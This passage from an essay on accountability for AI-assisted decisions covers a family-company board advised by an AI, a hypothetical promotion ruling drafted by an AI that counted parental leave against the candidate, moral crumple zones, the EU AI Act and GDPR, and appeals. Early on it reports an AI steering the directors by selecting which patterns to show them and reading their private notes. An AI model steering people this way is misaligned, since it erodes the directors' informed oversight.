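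Brandon Hutcheson, who works for the technology company HSO, told the institute about a European family company almost 200 years old. Its board had to decide whether to automate two plants for €140 million and what to do with €600 million of reserves. For six months the AI only read the company's papers and recorded its meetings. It then attended every board meeting and showed the directors patterns in their behaviour, such as who did most of the talking and how quickly they agreed, but it did not recommend or rank any option.

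According to Hutcheson, the two most talkative directors' share of the speaking time fell from nearly two-thirds to well under half within four meetings. The board took about twice as long to agree on disputed questions and sent two recommendations back for more evidence. The AI also traced the directors' reluctance to automate back to a project that had failed 20 years earlier and came up 17 times in a decade of minutes.

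But the AI overlooked the plant's importance to the town, where the company was the largest employer. A director from the family's third generation noticed the omission, and the board spread the programme over four years instead of three. The board also kept the reserves, which the AI had treated as money to optimise, because they allowed the family to refuse a takeover or outside investors.

This is one speaker's account of an unnamed company, with no similar board for comparison, so it can't show that the decisions improved. The board is still a good model for accountability, because the directors cast every vote and could explain why they had departed from the AI's view. But the AI influenced them by selecting which patterns to show. It also had access to their private notes, which revealed that on disputed questions one director in three had doubts they never raised, and directors who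 know the AI has this access may write less down.

### One wrong promotion and five explanations

Most organisations are more likely to use an AI in a staff dispute than to put one on the board. Suppose two engineers, Maya and Tom, apply to lead a team, and the company promotes Tom. Maya complains, and a panel of three has an AI compare the two files and draft a ruling, which the panel adopts. The ruling favours Tom because he "delivered consistently over 24 months". Maya was on parental leave for seven of those months, but the AI treated them only as months in which she finished no projects.

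Everyone involved can point to somebody else.

| Who | What they did | Their excuse | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Supplied a general-purpose LLM | Its terms told customers to review decisions about staff | Warned about known errors and provided usable logs |
| Configurer | Told the AI to reward consistent delivery over 24 months | Copied the wording from the promotion policy | Tested how the AI treats leave |
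| Chair | Used the AI and allowed 20 minutes for the case | Expected the reviewer to catch mistakes | Allowed more time or not used the AI |
| Other members | Accepted the draft | Nobody told them about the leave | Read both files first |
| Reviewer | Signed the ruling after six minutes | Could see the draft but not the instructions | Refused to sign without them |

Maya doesn't need to work out which of them was most at fault. If the ruling was discriminatory, her claim would normally be against the company, whether or not it used an AI. The company could then try to recover money from the vendor, though the contract may limit this. Maya would have little chance of suing the vendor directly. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they don't cover discrimination or lost pay on its own.

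It is harder to decide whom to blame inside the company. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it does. It can then seem unfair to blame any of them, because none had enough control. The mistake in Maya's case came from an instruction that a person wrote and nobody tested, so the case only looks like a gap of this kind. If the model had started to penalise leave without any such instruction, it would be harder to blame the configurer, but the chair would still have chosen to use an untested system in a decision about somebody's career.

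### When the reviewer takes the blame

In practice, the reviewer may take most of the blame, because their signature is on the ruling. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warns of this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over the system. This protects its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

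One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Operators who thought the valve had closed made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them. Maya's reviewer was in a similar position, because a polished draft with no visible warnings looked as though somebody had already checked it.

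One reply is that organisations can prevent this by assigning duties in advance. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people assign responsibility for a technology, not on how complex it is. The company could make the configurer responsible for testing the instructions, the chair for allowing enough time and the reviewer for checking the reasons against the files.

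A list of duties is right but incomplete, and it can also create a crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for rulings they could not properly review. This happens if the company names a reviewer and then gives them 60 cases a day. Each duty has to come with the power to carry it out. The reviewer needs to see the instructions and the original files, and to be able to stop a ruling without the chair's permission. A company can check this by asking when the reviewer last stopped a ruling and what happened to them afterwards.

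Experiments on deference to AI have shown that even a reviewer with enough time and authority will miss some errors, so treating every missed error as negligence would be unfair.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to make decisions on promotion or dismissal, among other uses at work. The same applies to systems that help judges research or apply the law, and to those that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's preamble limits this last group to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. An AI that drafts arbitration awards would therefore probably qualify, while one that only books the hearing would not. It is less clear whether an internal complaints panel counts as dispute resolution, but Maya's case would probably be covered anyway because it concerns a promotion.

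The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A company counts as the provider if it changes a general-purpose assistant's purpose in a way that makes the assistant high-risk. It then can't assume that its vendor will carry the heavier duties. The configurer of Maya's panel may have made such a change without realising it.

The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The employer has to:

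- give the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system
- tell the people concerned that it is helping to make decisions about them

Someone seriously harmed by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. These duties help prevent a moral crumple zone, because a reviewer without real authority would not meet the standard.

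The Act's original date for these duties was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment and dispute resolution. Employers should therefore check the date in the current consolidated text, not in a 2024 copy. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This rules out an AI mediator that monitors an employee's voice for anger.

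Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the employee can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

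A human signature might not be enough to take an employer's decision out of Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, and the person affected might get no explanation from either company.

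Suppose the AI gives Tom 82 points and Maya 64, and panels at the company almost always choose the higher score. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the scores could count as the decision even though three people signed the ruling. That case was about a score that one company passed to another, so a court would have to extend it to a score that an employer produces for itself. But the purpose of the rule seems to apply equally well to both.

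If the company's own figures showed that its panels had followed the AI in 196 of 200 cases, Maya could cite them as evidence that the panels drew strongly on it. The company could answer that the AI was usually right, but this would be convincing only if panel members had written down their own views before seeing the AI's scores.

### What arbitrators and Indian courts are told

Guidance for arbitrators generally keeps responsibility with the human. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's guidelines bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their personal mandate to an AI. The Quebec court that annulled an award that cited invented authorities took a similar view.

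India's Supreme Court published 57 draft regulations on the use of AI in courts on 3 June 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* reports that under these rules AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and accountability rests "exclusively" with the human who decides. A month later, the court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on AI-invented material as precedent.

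Holding one person solely accountable makes it clear whom to ask about a decision. This works well for invented case citations, which a judge can look up, but less well when the error comes from a hidden instruction or a change in the vendor's model, which a judge cannot see. The judge could then become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

The lawyers Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma argue in their blog post that arbitration should not copy the whole Indian draft, because a court is a single institution, whereas in an arbitration the lawyers, the arbitrators and the institution may all use AI for different purposes. They also point out that the draft has few rules on how lawyers and parties use AI. In December 2025, an Abu Dhabi court ordered a law firm that had cited AI-generated authorities to pay 282,508 dirhams for its opponent's wasted time.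 The order was reasonable because the firm was in the best position to check the citations.

In company disputes, as in arbitration, both the parties and the decision-makers may use AI. Maya may use a chatbot to write her complaint, her manager may use another to answer it, and the panel may use a third. A policy that covers only the panel's AI would leave out the other two.

The blog post cites a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case in which 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI helping to calculate damages, costs and interest, while 66% supported having it summarise submissions. A company could draw a similar line by letting an AI add up project hours freely but requiring a full record whenever it compares two people.

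### A record for Maya's case

The record should let someone who was not there work out how the company reached its decision. It might have looked like this if the panel had handled the case better.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who set the instructions? | A named analyst in personnel wrote version 4 and the chair approved it. The analyst tested it on ten pairs of files that were identical except for a period of leave. |
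| What did the AI see? | Both applications, two years of appraisals and project lists, and the promotion policy. It had no leave records. |
| What did it produce? | The full draft in favour of Tom, with the model's name and version, the time, and the results of any other runs. |
| What did the members think beforehand? | Two preferred Tom and one preferred Maya. Each wrote two sentences of reasons before opening the draft. |
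| What did they change, and why? | They removed the comparison over 24 months, because Maya was on leave for seven of them, and compared her 17 months of work with the same months of Tom's. |
| Who made the decision? | The three named members, by two votes to one for Tom, because he had led larger projects. |
| How can Maya appeal? | Within 15 working days, to a named manager from another division who has not seen the AI's draft. |

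The second of these entries shows that withholding the leave records, perhaps to protect Maya's privacy, made the error possible. The AI needed the dates of her leave, but not the reason for it. The company should also record runs that nobody used, because otherwise a chair could run the AI five times and keep the answer they liked.

Somebody outside the panel, such as the company secretary, should store the members' first answers before releasing the draft. If members record those answers afterwards, they may wrongly remember that they always agreed with the final ruling.

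Records can make people cautious in unhelpful ways. A member who expects a lawyer to read their first answer may write only that "both candidates are strong". The company can't promise that a court will never see the record, but it can reduce this caution by asking for a provisional choice and one reason, and by promising not to penalise members who later change their minds.

Maya should see the instructions, the draft and everything about herself. She shouldn't automatically see Tom's appraisals, though she needs enough of the comparison to challenge it. The company should also tell Tom about the appeal, since he could lose the post. The AI Act requires employers to keep logs for six months, which may be too short, so the company should keep the whole record for at least as long as Maya could bring a claim.

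### An appeal to someone who has not seen the AI's answer

If the manager hearing the appeal reads the AI's draft first, they may defer to it, as the panel might have done. They should read the original files and Maya's arguments, then write down a provisional decision, before reading either the draft or the panel's ruling. The ruling should wait too because it may repeat the draft's reasoning in the members' own words.

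The manager should open the record only after that, to check whether the panel followed the procedure. This is a separate question from whether the panel chose the right person, since it could have done either without the other.

Maya may mention the AI in her appeal, for example by writing that it ignored her leave. Someone other than the manager can split her appeal into two parts, one about who should have been promoted and one about how the panel decided, and hold back the second until the manager has reached a provisional view. The manager will still know that Maya lost, so they can't be entirely neutral. They also shouldn't ask the same model for a second opinion, since it could easily repeat its mistake.

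The appeal has to be able to change something. If Tom has led the team for four months by the time Maya wins her appeal, the company may be unwilling to move him. It could make the promotion provisional until the deadline for appeals has passed, or decide in advance what else it can offer her, such as the next suitable post or the difference in pay.

### How much to disclose

Organisations have a strong reason to tell people about the AI when the AI could affect the result. Maya couldn't have discovered the problem with her leave if she had thought three people wrote the ruling themselves. The panel members would also check the draft more carefully if they expected her to read it.

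There are reasonable objections to disclosing everything. If every ruling lists the spellchecker and the software that transcribed the meeting, people will stop reading the list. Some may distrust a sound decision only because an AI helped with it. Employees could also practise on a model they know the panel uses. The Silicon Valley center's guidelines leave disclosure to case-by-case judgment.

A sensible rule for a company would be to disclose any AI that ranked people, summarised evidence, suggested an outcome or wrote reasons. The company can name the exact model after both sides have made their submissions. A panel need not mention an AI that only corrected spelling, provided the corrections didn't change the meaning.

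### Can an employee refuse an AI mediator?

At work, consent protects people less than disclosure does. Suppose the company offers Maya and her manager an AI mediator before the panel meets. Maya could reasonably worry that refusing will make her look difficult, and that accepting will give her employer a transcript of what she really thinks of her manager.

European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely to their employer's processing of their data, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer therefore normally needs another legal basis. Maya's employer would be unwise to rely on her consent as the exception that permits a fully automated decision under Article 22.

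On the other hand, it would be patronising to assume that no employee can make a real choice. Maya might prefer an AI to a human mediator from personnel who has lunch with her manager every week. She may find it easier to write to a machine at home in the evening than to talk across a table. She can also try it and then refuse the terms. Banning AI mediation because employees can't consent perfectly would take that option away from her.

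How freely people can choose an AI mediator depends on what happens when they refuse one. The company should make a human mediator the default and offer the AI as an alternative, so that nobody has to object to the AI. An outsider or a union representative can record Maya's choice without telling her manager why she made it. Staff representatives could also help choose the system and decide who may read its logs. If the manager wants the AI and Maya doesn't, they should use the human mediator, because the manager has less to lose.

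The company can start checking whether employees have a real choice about using the AI mediator by counting how many refuse it. If 98% accept, they may like it, or they may be afraid to refuse. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the company could help distinguish the two. So could comparing the later appraisals and promotions of employees who refused with those of employees who accepted, though a small firm may have too few refusals to learn much.
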